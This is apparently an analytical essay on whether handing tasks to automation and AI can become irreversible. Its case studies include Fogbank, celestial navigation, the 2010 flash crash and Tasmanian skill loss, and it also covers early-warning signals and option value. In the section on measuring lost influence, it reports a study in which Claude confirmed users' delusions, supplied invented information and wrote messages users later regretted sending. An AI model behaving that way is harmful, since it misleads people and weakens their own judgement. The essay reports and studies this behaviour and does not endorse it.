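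The sabotage is speculative, and a government that wanted to control the temperature would have a strong reason to keep the cooling going. McKinnon argues that nobody should count on governments to behave well when the losses could be enormous and would fall on other people, but does not claim to know that governments would behave so badly. That seems a good reason not to become dependent on such a scheme, but it does not show that backups would do more harm than good once people depended on it.

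Governments also do not always take affordable precautions. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. By one estimate, three billion extra doses would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits for at most $120 billion, yet production remained far too low. A slow exit would also leave time for other disasters. One model put the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 per cent a year. If that figure were right and stayed constant, the chance over the 50 years needed to phase out one degree of cooling would be 1 − 0.991⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, though a single model is weak support for it. Survivors of such a war would be poorly placed to cope with rapid warming as well.

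The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* concedes that only a global calamity could both stop a large scheme and prevent every country from restarting it for several years. Parker and Irvine accept that backups would be useless in such a calamity. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely one is and how far to trust governments before one. The dispute continues. In June 2026, *‘Termination shock’* (Pierrehumbert, Slingo and colleagues, 2026) urged people to trust expert warnings about the planetary risks of geoengineering.

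The economic model in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) treats termination shock as a default on "ecological debt". Removing carbon dioxide from the air reduces the debt, so a later stop does less damage. In the model, geoengineering with no risk of a sudden stop discourages research into carbon removal, because it lowers the carbon prices that reward inventors. The risk of a stop partly restores their incentive. By removing carbon, people could reduce the warming that the particles offset and need fewer flights each decade, but they would have to keep the scheme running in the meantime.

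If many countries could keep the cooling going, no single country could end it. Parker and Irvine count this as protection against a shock, but they acknowledge that a poor region suffering serious harm from the scheme might be unable to stop it. Its people would have lost control of their climate to more powerful governments, even if the scheme ran as planned.

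## Has lost control or lost knowledge been recovered before?

Nobody has ever had to wind down a geoengineering scheme, so estimates of what that would take are partly guesswork. But people have lost knowledge or control in other fields and tried to get it back. Even the losses that had nothing to do with automation are useful here, because a society that wants to run something by hand again faces much the same problem however it lost the ability.

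### A recipe with something missing

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the US Navy carries on submarines. The government stopped making it in the 1990s and then dismantled the plant. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, the NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left.

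NNSA recognised the danger at the start and made a sensible plan. It would open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before production began. Meanwhile, staff would practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and researchers would develop a substitute that was easier to make. But nobody had built a new manufacturing plant at the site for 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about the safety rules, so the plant opened about a year late. NNSA moved the pilot plant's funding to other warheads for a time. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, even though its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against this kind of confidence in past success.

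In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million solving the production problems, $23 million developing a substitute after all, and $24 million keeping the assembly plant on stand-by, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

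The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* explains what had gone wrong, drawing on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal. Staff had reconstructed the process from old records, but the new Fogbank was purer than the original. The warheads needed the impurity, so NNSA had to change the process to restore it. The original workers may never have known that the impurity mattered. If so, even complete records of what they knew would have left that out.

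NNSA denied having forgotten how to make Fogbank. In its answers in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had faced the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from nothing, made worse by retirements. The Center itself read the audit as evidence of bad management, not of missing expertise. The dates partly support this reading, since the plant and the first warhead were late by almost exactly the same amount. But the plant's delay did so much damage only because people needed that time to relearn the process.

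The overrun was between 1 and 3 per cent of the programme's estimated cost, which varied from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion as NNSA changed its plans and its accounting. It excludes the cost of the new plant and the trials NNSA had planned from the start. About eight years passed between the decision to make Fogbank again and success. The navy could wait because it still had the old warheads and could replace some of their ageing parts, so B was longer than R in the buffer test.

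### Three hours of stars

The navy gave up another skill, celestial navigation, on purpose. Sailors can find their position by using a sextant to measure how high the stars stand above the horizon. The pole star's height in degrees, for example, is roughly the ship's latitude, so an error of a sixtieth of a degree shifts the calculated position by one nautical mile. An instructor at the US Naval Academy told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that a skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles. Satellite navigation (GPS) is usually accurate to a few metres and works when clouds hide the stars.

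The navy's university training programme stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000 and the Naval Academy removed it in 2006, according to the navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015). The Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* dates the end of the academy's full course nearly a decade earlier, so the skill seems to have declined in stages.

The navy became aware of the gap because officers had begun to worry that satellites could malfunction or that an enemy could jam their signals, not because of a shipwreck. "The problem is there's no backup," said Ryan Rogers of the academy's navigation department, in a report by ExecutiveGov. The navy restored celestial navigation training for ships' navigators and their assistants in 2011, according to Ocean Navigator, and the academy resumed teaching it in 2015. Michigan Public (2016) reported that when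 an academy instructor asked a class of 20 who had ever found their position by the stars, one student halfheartedly raised a hand and another wavered.

The academy's remedy was three hours of lessons within an existing course, with homework and tests. The remedy could be this small because other people had kept the skill. The academy taught from the fifteenth edition of a standard textbook, and an instructor named Timothy Tisch offered it his own materials. Yachtsmen who wanted a backup were still buying sextants. In the early 1980s, a retired navy captain had set up a foundation devoted to navigation.

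Three hours of lessons is enough to learn the principles but probably not to find a ship's position reliably from a rolling deck. Arneson calls the lessons "familiarization". Some students get more practice, such as the academy's ocean racing team, which stops using GPS 50 miles from shore in a race to Bermuda.

The navy relearned the method while GPS was still running, so beginners' mistakes did no harm. This is a small example of the gradual return to human control that the thesis of irreversible handover rules out. The return is very limited because ships still rely on GPS every day. A sextant also replaces only the satellites' positioning service, not the exact time they supply to power grids.

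### A five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, takes its account of the main events from a joint report by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The plunge began with the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

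| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company's program begins to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | Buy orders have fallen below 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | E-mini trading resumes and prices steady, but many individual shares keep falling |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price, and most shares have recovered |

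The fund company had set its program to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had used people as well as software, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That sale took more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes.

The program's rule created a dangerous feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster even though few new buyers had appeared. For example, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands. If computers then pass the same contracts back and forth until the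 volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500.

There was also too little money on the buying side. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms acting as go-betweens in this market never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund company was selling.

The exchange's software was set to pause trading if a chain of automatic sales was about to push the price more than six index points, or about half a per cent, outside its normal range. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no sales went through. The pause was too short for anyone to work out what had happened, but long enough for new buy orders to arrive.

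Individual shares had no such pause across all exchanges. Many small investors had left standing orders to sell if prices fell, and these orders went through at whatever price was available. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from where they had been. The exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010). The cut-off was 60 per cent, so if an investor's shares had sold for half their earlier value, the sale was not cancelled.

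Market-wide halts had existed since 1988, but prices had not fallen far enough to trigger them. In 2012, the SEC lowered the first threshold from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. The later thresholds became 13 and 20 per cent. Falling prices triggered the halts on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

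Regulators first proposed pausing trading in a single share whenever its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reported. This pause took effect only after the price had moved too far. In 2013, the exchanges began to replace it with a system called limit up-limit down, which sets a moving band around each share's recent price and blocks trades outside the band. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

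The new rules also had faults. On 24 August 2015, they triggered more than a thousand trading pauses, many in shares that had only just reopened. The exchanges changed how they set reopening prices, and the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the system permanent. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, 2017), a study by SEC staff, found that sharp price reversals were rarer under the system than before single-share halts existed. Other factors may also have calmed markets, but the study found some evidence that the bands also worked better than the earlier pauses.

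Regulators regained control without bringing back human traders. They set limits in advance on how far a price may move, and software enforces those limits faster than any person could. This is control as Chin and colleagues define it, but it did not restore anyone's ability to run a market by hand.

### How many people does a skill need?

People have lived in Tasmania, a large island south of mainland Australia, for more than 30,000 years. Rising seas cut it off from the mainland at the end of the last ice age. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that over roughly the next 8,000 years Tasmanians lost a series of valuable tools and skills, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs. Henrich argues that this happened because too few people were left to learn from one another.

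In the model, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before, whose skill is z. Most people fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or talent. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Its peak is at z − α, so α measures how far a typical copy falls short. Its width is β, which measures how much the copies vary. If N people try, the best of them will on average have a skill of

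z − α + β(ln N + 0.577),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a mathematical constant. More learners mean a better chance of an exceptional one, whom the next generation can copy. The average person is always about β ln N below the best, so average skill changes from one generation to the next by the same amount as the best:

change = β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

This is positive only if N is larger than

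N* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

For a skill with α/β = 7, N* = exp(6.423), or about 616 people. With fewer learners, the skill declines a little in each generation, even if everyone tries as hard as before. The threshold rises quickly with difficulty, because each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies it by about 2.7. The last column of the table uses an estimate of about 4,000 for Tasmania's eighteenth-century population, which *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (Per Square Mile, 2012) quotes from a magazine article on Henrich's work.

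| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | People needed (N*) | Change per generation with 4,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | +4.87β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β |
| 10 | 12,370 | −1.13β |

The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Demography* explains that a population can get better at simple skills while it loses difficult ones. People may not notice the loss, because each generation sees only a small part of it.

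The table also shows a weakness in the model, since its prediction depends on α and β and nobody has measured either for a Tasmanian tool. If making a bone point had a difficulty of 7, then 4,000 people would have been more than enough to maintain the skill, and the model would predict improvement. It predicts a loss only if the difficulty was above about 8.9, or if people learned mostly within much smaller groups.

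Another weak point is the assumption that everyone can identify and learn from the best practitioner. If each learner instead copied a random person, average skill would change by 0.577β − α each generation, regardless of population size. The true effect of population size presumably lies between these extremes.

The archaeology is also in dispute. Excavations support the loss of bone tools, but wood, fibre and skins rarely survive, so the case that Tasmanians lost several other items depends partly on what mainland Australians used. If mainlanders invented some of these after the rising sea cut Tasmania off, Tasmanians never had them. According to Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and two colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that the Tasmanian record does not fit the predictions of models that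 link cultural complexity to population size. They found no data showing that a population's size directly affects how fast it innovates.

The anthropologist Dwight Read suggested that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the way they lived. On this view, dropping a tool they no longer needed was not a loss. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, defended against Read's critique the model in which small, isolated populations tend to lose complex technology. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* also holds that they do. We can't settle the matter by looking at what the Tasmanians did next, because British colonisation in the nineteenth century killed most of them within a few decades, through violence and disease.

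So Tasmania is weak evidence that a whole society has lost skills in this way, but the model's logic is still worth taking seriously because it describes a kind of loss that tests of individual doctors or pupils would miss. Suppose automation reduces the number of people practising a trade from 5,000 to 500, and the trade has a difficulty of 7. Average skill would go from rising by about 2.1β in each generation of learners to falling by about 0.2β, even though no practitioner had forgotten anything. Books, films and good teachers would reduce α and might prevent the decline, though judging by the Fogbank records, they would not always do so.

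### When the helpers are in trouble too

Recovery depends on having something left to learn from. NNSA recovered its process with old records, a surviving pilot plant and help from several laboratories and private companies. The navy had textbooks and outside experts. After the flash crash, investigators could reconstruct the afternoon from a log of every trade. If Henrich is right, thousands of years were not enough for the Tasmanians to recover without written records or outsiders to learn from.

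Each recovery also took place in a society that otherwise worked. The engineers who struggled with Fogbank had electricity, salaries and computers, and their colleagues' improved simulations made it easier to assess a substitute. The technicians who repaired the recent outages had similar support. If many systems failed at once, the people needed for one repair would be needed for the others too.

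Suppose that relearning how to run one system takes ten experts one year, and that a country has 30 such experts. The country can then recover three systems a year, which is ample if only one fails. If 30 fail together and their buffers last two years, the experts can recover six before the buffers of the other 24 run out. The experts could train more people, but time spent teaching would delay the first repairs. Some systems might also depend on others, so that nobody could restart the water plants before the power stations.

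Successful recoveries are also easier to find than failures. We know about Fogbank because the government spent enough on recovering it to attract auditors, and the navy announced its new lessons in a press release. An organisation that loses a skill and never tries to recover it has nothing to announce and may not know what it has lost.

This could badly distort any estimate based on known cases. Imagine 100 losses of which people recover half. If someone writes up 80 per cent of the recoveries but only 10 per cent of the permanent losses, a researcher will find 40 recoveries and 5 failures and conclude that people succeed almost nine times in ten. Some bias runs in the other direction, because a factory that solves its problem by phoning a retired foreman doesn't make the news, while some permanent losses are famous. Nobody today knows exactly how the Byzantines made Greek fire, a liquid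 that burned on water, but we know they had it because they burned enemy fleets with it and people on both sides wrote about it. A lost method of running a water plant would probably leave much less evidence.

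## Why is the point of no return hard to locate in advance?

The US Navy was late to notice that its officers had forgotten how to navigate by the stars, but a few hours of lessons were enough to start fixing the problem. People who relied on many automated systems at once would need to notice such a loss before the point of no return, and most of the information they normally collect would not help them do so.

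### Good results can hide lost ability

Most organisations judge their work by its results, and a handover usually improves them. Ben, the learner in the worked example of Huang and Vishnoi's model, shows how misleading those results can be. The last column gives his average loss, or shortfall from perfection, on all his tasks, including those the AI did.

| Time | Ben's own skill | Average loss on all his work |
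|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A manager who saw only the results would notice a small setback around time 5 and conclude that Ben had improved overall. By time 10 his output is better than ever, but he can hardly do any of the work himself.

Testing Ben without the AI would help less than one might expect. He was on the losing side of the boundary from the start, but his unaided skill kept rising until shortly before time 2, so an early test would have shown progress. To recognise the danger, the manager would also need to know how much Ben delegated and where the boundary lay.

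A better AI makes the good period last longer. Someone who started at Ben's level and never used AI would match an AI of skill 0.5 after 0.74 units of time, one of skill 0.8 after 5.1 units and one of skill 0.9 after 10.9. Until then, the learner with the AI may get better results than the one without it.

Political institutions could mislead observers in the same way. In the future Sahoo describes, elections still take place, but representatives ratify whatever the algorithms recommend. A researcher who counted elections or measured turnout would find nothing wrong.

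### Nobody measures the whole

An organisation that did test its staff would learn only about itself. For example, 20 electricity companies might each have an emergency plan to borrow engineers from the other 19 if their control software fails. If every company then let its own engineers go, all 20 plans would rely on people who no longer worked in the industry, but an inspector who read only one plan would still think the backup was sensible.

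Public statistics have a similar gap. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator can capture the shift to AI agents. Figures on investment, companies' use of AI, robots, data centres' electricity use and future jobs belong to separate fields of statistics, so the paper sets them side by side instead of merging them into one series. Even together, they mostly record how much people use AI, not whether anyone could still do the work without it.

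The boundary may also move while researchers are looking for it, since in Huang and Vishnoi's model it falls as AI improves. The Turkish pupils practised with GPT-4 in 2023, and pupils today can use much stronger models. An accurate estimate of how much delegation was safe then could be too high now.

It is also unclear how much ability people had to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues start from institutions that serve people fairly well, and studies of AI's effect on skill usually start measuring when the AI is introduced. Some abilities may already have been declining. In an international survey of adult skills, the share of Americans at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, before most of them had used a chatbot. Lower initial ability leaves less room for error, since beginners in the model lose the skill at much lower levels of delegation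 than experts do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but usually know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

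A city in 1905, for example, could easily have kept cars out, but nobody there could have foreseen the smog. By the 1950s, chemists had traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to exhaust fumes, but by then people had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they could drive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and how groups with an interest in keeping it form around it.

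Deskilling makes the dilemma worse, because people lose the skills needed to take back control while the evidence is still being gathered. At the imaginary water plant whose veterans gradually leave, only about three people would still be able to set doses by hand by the end of a 20-year study.

Forecasts can also create the dependence they predict. Collingridge called one version of this the "hedging circle". Energy planners expect demand to grow and build more power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which makes the forecast look correct. A company that expects AI to write all its code may stop training programmers. Ten years later it cannot manage without AI, and its managers may conclude that they predicted correctly.

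The dilemma is not absolute, because an entrenched technology can still be changed in some respects. Los Angeles never gave up cars, but from the 1970s regulators forced manufacturers to clean up the exhaust, and the air improved greatly. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power, and points out that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and developed ideas for keeping technology controllable. His argument is best read as a warning about what tends to happen when people simply wait for evidence.

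### Learning by disconnecting

One way to get the evidence sooner is to switch a technology off on purpose. The political theorist Langdon Winner proposed this in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and called it "epistemological Luddism", meaning Luddism as a way of gaining knowledge. A group would agree to do without a technology such as cars, television or the telephone for a time. Its members would expect something like an addict's withdrawal and would carefully record each need, habit and discomfort that appeared. They would then decide whether they wanted the technology back, and on what terms. Winner later had students give up one everyday technology for a week and write down what happened.

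Winner thought people could study institutions in the same way. Reformers of a school or public agency might disconnect an important link for a while. He expected "chaos and confusion", but considered this useful information about what the institution had been relying on.

With this method, people may discover that they depend on something they had barely noticed, or that they hardly miss something they thought essential. The method also tests the whole arrangement, including the equipment and the habits of everyone involved, which an examination of individual skill cannot do.

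Winner's proposal works less well for the systems that matter most here. He ruled out anything that would endanger life or safety, which excludes shutting off a city's electricity or a hospital's ventilators. A student who gives up a phone for a week can still rely on friends who have theirs, and so learns little about what would happen if everyone lost their phones at once.

A safe test of whether people can manage without an automated system has to stop before serious harm begins, but the point of no return depends on how long recovery would take after that. For example, a railway testing whether its staff could run trains without the signalling software would sensibly do so at night, when there are few trains. Success with four trains an hour would not show that staff could handle forty. If they had still not got the trains moving by six in the morning, managers would have to turn the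 software back on before the rush hour. They would know only that the staff needed more than one night, and the extra time could be anything from days to years.

Winner thought the most important option was to stop repairing technologies that were already failing and look for something new. He had in mind the endless expansion of motorways, suburbs and centralised water supplies. Stopping repairs might be reasonable for a motorway with other roads nearby. For a water supply, it would satisfy his own rule about safety only if people already had another source, and then they would not depend on the failing one.

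### Warning signs from lakes

Ecologists have looked for signs that a running system is approaching a threshold. For example, a shallow lake that receives more and more fertiliser from nearby farms can suddenly turn from clear to murky and stay murky. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, acknowledge that predicting such thresholds is extremely difficult, but report growing evidence of warning signals common to many kinds of system.

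The basic signal is a slower recovery from shocks. A ball in a steep bowl soon rolls back to the bottom after a push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return and wanders further from the centre. Let x be a system's distance from its usual state, and suppose that each week it keeps a fraction a of the previous week's distance and receives a new random shock:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise.

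If the noise has variance σ² and the system has settled into a steady pattern of fluctuation, its variance V must be the same from one week to the next. So V = a²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − a²).

| a | Share of a shock left after five weeks | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33σ² |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96σ² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26σ² |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.3σ² |

At a = 1 the system would no longer recover from shocks at all. As a approached 1, an observer who knew nothing about the causes could see shocks fading more slowly and fluctuations growing. Each week's value would also become more like the last, because the correlation between them equals a.

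Watching for warning signals has worked in an experiment on a real lake in Wisconsin, where researchers gradually added top predators over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that the signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes sediment from another lake showing that its water flickered between clear and murky for years before it stayed murky.

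Ordinary monitoring records have been much less useful. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton data from nine lakes around the world. Most signals did no better than chance, and a recent machine-learning method also performed poorly. Methods that combined several records did slightly better.

The point of no return may be hard to locate partly because records are short. The lake records used by O'Brien and colleagues covered 9 to 30 years, with a median of 17. With one measurement a year for 17 years and a true value of a of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about √(0.75/17) = 0.21. The estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, which includes both quick and very slow recovery. Records of human skill often contain even fewer measurements. PISA, for instance, tests pupils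 only once every three or four years.

Warning signals can also appear when there is no threshold nearby. If the typical size of the shocks doubles while a stays at 0.5, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.33 times the original σ², slightly more than if a had risen to 0.9. An observer could avoid this mistake by checking the correlation, which would not have changed. But *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always produce warning signals even though they have no critical transition.

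Even a fairly good signal would raise many false alarms if most systems were safe. O'Brien and colleagues had 44 records that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. A signal that flagged 80 per cent of the records leading up to a transition and 20 per cent of the others would give 35 correct warnings and 48 false ones.

Other transitions come without warning. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) notes that variance does not always rise beforehand and that some classes of sudden change may give no signal. A single large shock can also push a healthy system over the boundary. The village bus that needs 30 passengers might have a steady 40 until an office closes and 12 of them stop travelling. The route would then start to decline, although its earlier records showed no sign of danger. AI could cause similar shocks, because its abilities often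 improve in steps when a company releases a new model.

Researchers looking for early warnings also have to measure the right quantity. According to *Time scale of resilience loss*, a lake's salinity is not closely tied to an algal bloom and so would not be expected to give warning of one. The same problem arises in Huang and Vishnoi's model. When an expert with nearly full skill briefly delegates a little more than usual, the extra delegation fades at a rate of 3(1 − θₐ)², where θₐ is the AI's skill. It takes 0.9 units of time to fade by half with an AI of skill 0.5, but 5.8 with one of skill 0.8 and 23 with one of skill 0.9. This slowdown is a warning that tests of the expert's skill alone would miss, because an expert who works alone closes any small remaining gap in skill at the same speed however good the AI is.

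*Just Before Collapse* (Kloor, 2009) quotes a passage from Scheffer and colleagues suggesting that people may discover where thresholds are if they can observe repeated transitions, as they can in lakes. There are many hospitals and water companies, so researchers might eventually learn how far such organisations can automate before they cannot go back, though some would have to go too far first. Humanity as a whole cannot learn this way, because it has no comparable case to observe and would not get a second attempt.

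O'Brien and colleagues recommend that ecologists move away from looking for critical transitions and develop ways to predict any loss of resilience. The advice also applies to automated systems. An organisation that takes longer to recover from each software failure than from the last has good reason to worry, whether or not a threshold lies ahead.

### Attempts to measure lost influence

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also began to look for lost influence directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone who cares about a forest but is too busy to comment on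 a plan to clear it might ask an AI to write the comment and end up submitting a view they do not hold.

Sharma and colleagues usually could not see what people did after a conversation, so they mainly counted conversations with the potential for this kind of harm, using Claude itself to classify them. The most common severe problem, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

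Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and they may have become more comfortable confiding in an AI. Users also gave the potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on ratings could mistake an increase in harm for greater user satisfaction.

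The method can detect troubling patterns within a conversation, but it cannot follow a person from one conversation to the next. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes much of what the irreversible handover thesis covers. Sharma and colleagues do not count someone as disempowered if they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. By the same reasoning, a town where nobody could treat water by hand would not count as disempowered, as long as its residents understood their situation and acted according to their values.

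Sienicki and Sienicki describe the agency of humanity as a whole on a scale from 0, meaning no meaningful human agency, to 1, meaning strong human influence, but they offer the scale as conceptual shorthand, not as a finished measure. Anyone assigning a score would have to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The score would also not show how influence was distributed, so a country where everyone had some say might score the same as one where half the people had a great deal and the rest had none. And a low score would describe only the present, whereas locating a point of no return requires knowing whether people could still recover their influence.

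Huang and Vishnoi suggest a narrower measurement that comes closer to finding a boundary. Researchers would record how many tasks people delegate, occasionally give them tasks to do alone, and test the AI by itself on comparable work. With enough results over time, they could estimate the boundary for the skill being tested and check whether people on opposite sides of it diverge. Having people occasionally work without AI is a small and fairly safe version of Winner's experiment. The method would not detect a loss of political influence or a shortage of teachers and equipment.

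Figures such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent of its research measure how much work has been delegated, but not how well the same researchers would do without AI.

### Can an unknown threshold guide action?

A sceptic could object that a threshold nobody can locate is useless for making decisions. Warnings about it would apply equally to the first automated task and the last, so people would have no reason to stop at one place instead of another. They might also give up real benefits, such as safer hospitals, to avoid a danger that was still far away or did not exist.

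People can often make sensible decisions without knowing exactly where the point of no return lies. Suppose engineers believe that an organisation will lose the ability to work unaided somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent automation, with every point in that range equally likely. Moving from 20 to 25 per cent then has a 5 in 40, or one in eight, chance of crossing the boundary. If the move would save 1 million and crossing the boundary would cost 20 million, the expected loss of 2.5 million exceeds the saving, so the organisation should stay at 20 per cent. The same is true for any cost above 8 million. The organisation can automate freely up to 20 per cent, because the engineers see no such risk below that level.

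This reply works only if the evidence rules out some possible locations for the boundary. If the boundary could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent and crossing it would be catastrophic, we would have to reject almost any automation by the same arithmetic. For society as a whole, we are not far from that position, since no study has established even a rough range. The sceptic is therefore right that we cannot yet use the idea of a global threshold to decide how much automation is too much.

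A precise figure without good evidence could do more harm than admitting that the figure is unknown. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, became the basis for an incorrect limit on safe exposure. A regulator who treated Park and colleagues' figure of 0.85 as a safe limit for AI would risk a similar mistake.

Decisions about a particular service are easier, because people can estimate how long it could manage without its software and how long they would need to take over. For example, an airport might be able to keep aircraft safely on the ground for a day, and its controllers might need three to ten hours to switch to older methods. Neither estimate is exact, but together they give the airport at least 14 hours to spare.

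## What keeps a handover reversible?

An airport can switch to older methods within hours only if somebody keeps paying for controllers who know them. In most years this spending seems to achieve nothing, because the automated system works. Economists have a method for working out when the spending is worthwhile.

### What an open option is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a choice between preserving a redwood forest and logging it. Owners who preserve the forest can still log it later, but logging can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more about the forest's value should be more reluctant to log than a comparison of average benefits suggests. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value".

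Suppose a town can automate its water plant in either of two ways, and consider two periods of ten years each. Full handover yields a benefit of 10 per period. But if the system proves harmful, the town loses 100 in the second period, because it has no way back. A reversible version yields only 8 per period, since the town also pays for trained operators and hand valves. If this version proves harmful, the town can drop it after the first period and get 0 in the second. With a probability q of harm, the expected totals are

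full handover: 20(1 − q) + (10 − 100)q = 20 − 110q

reversible version: 16(1 − q) + 8q = 16 − 8q.

The reversible version is better when q, the chance of harm, exceeds about 4 per cent (102q > 4). If q is 10 per cent, the reversible version is worth 15.2 and full handover is worth 9. If q is 1 per cent, full handover is worth 18.9 and the reversible version 15.9, so keeping the handover reversible would waste the town's money.

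This calculation assumes that the town always notices the harm in time and that leaving costs nothing. If the town notices with probability d and leaving costs E, the reversible version is better when

q > 4 / (2 + d(100 − E)).

| Chance of noticing harm in time | Cost of leaving | Reversible version is better if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 7.7% |
| 100% | 60 | 9.5% |
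| 50% | 60 | 18% |

A way out of an automated system is worth much less to people who may not notice that they need it, or who would find it very difficult or expensive to use. Practice, drills, manual equipment and alternative suppliers can keep leaving easy. Granting authority in stages gives people a better chance of noticing harm while leaving is still easy.

Option value does not always count against automation, because delay can also cause irreversible losses. For example, a hospital that puts off adopting better diagnostic software may lose patients it could have saved.

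### Practice without the machine

An employer can require staff to do a fixed share of their work unaided. Park and colleagues simulated such rules for an AI with a capability of 0.9 relative to a human expert. The table compares their results with the skill levels that Huang and Vishnoi's formula gives for people who delegate as much work as the rule allows, using the formula's default forgetting strength.

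| Share of work done unaided | Capability in simulations by Park and colleagues | Skill calculated from Huang and Vishnoi's formula |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.53 | 0.25 |

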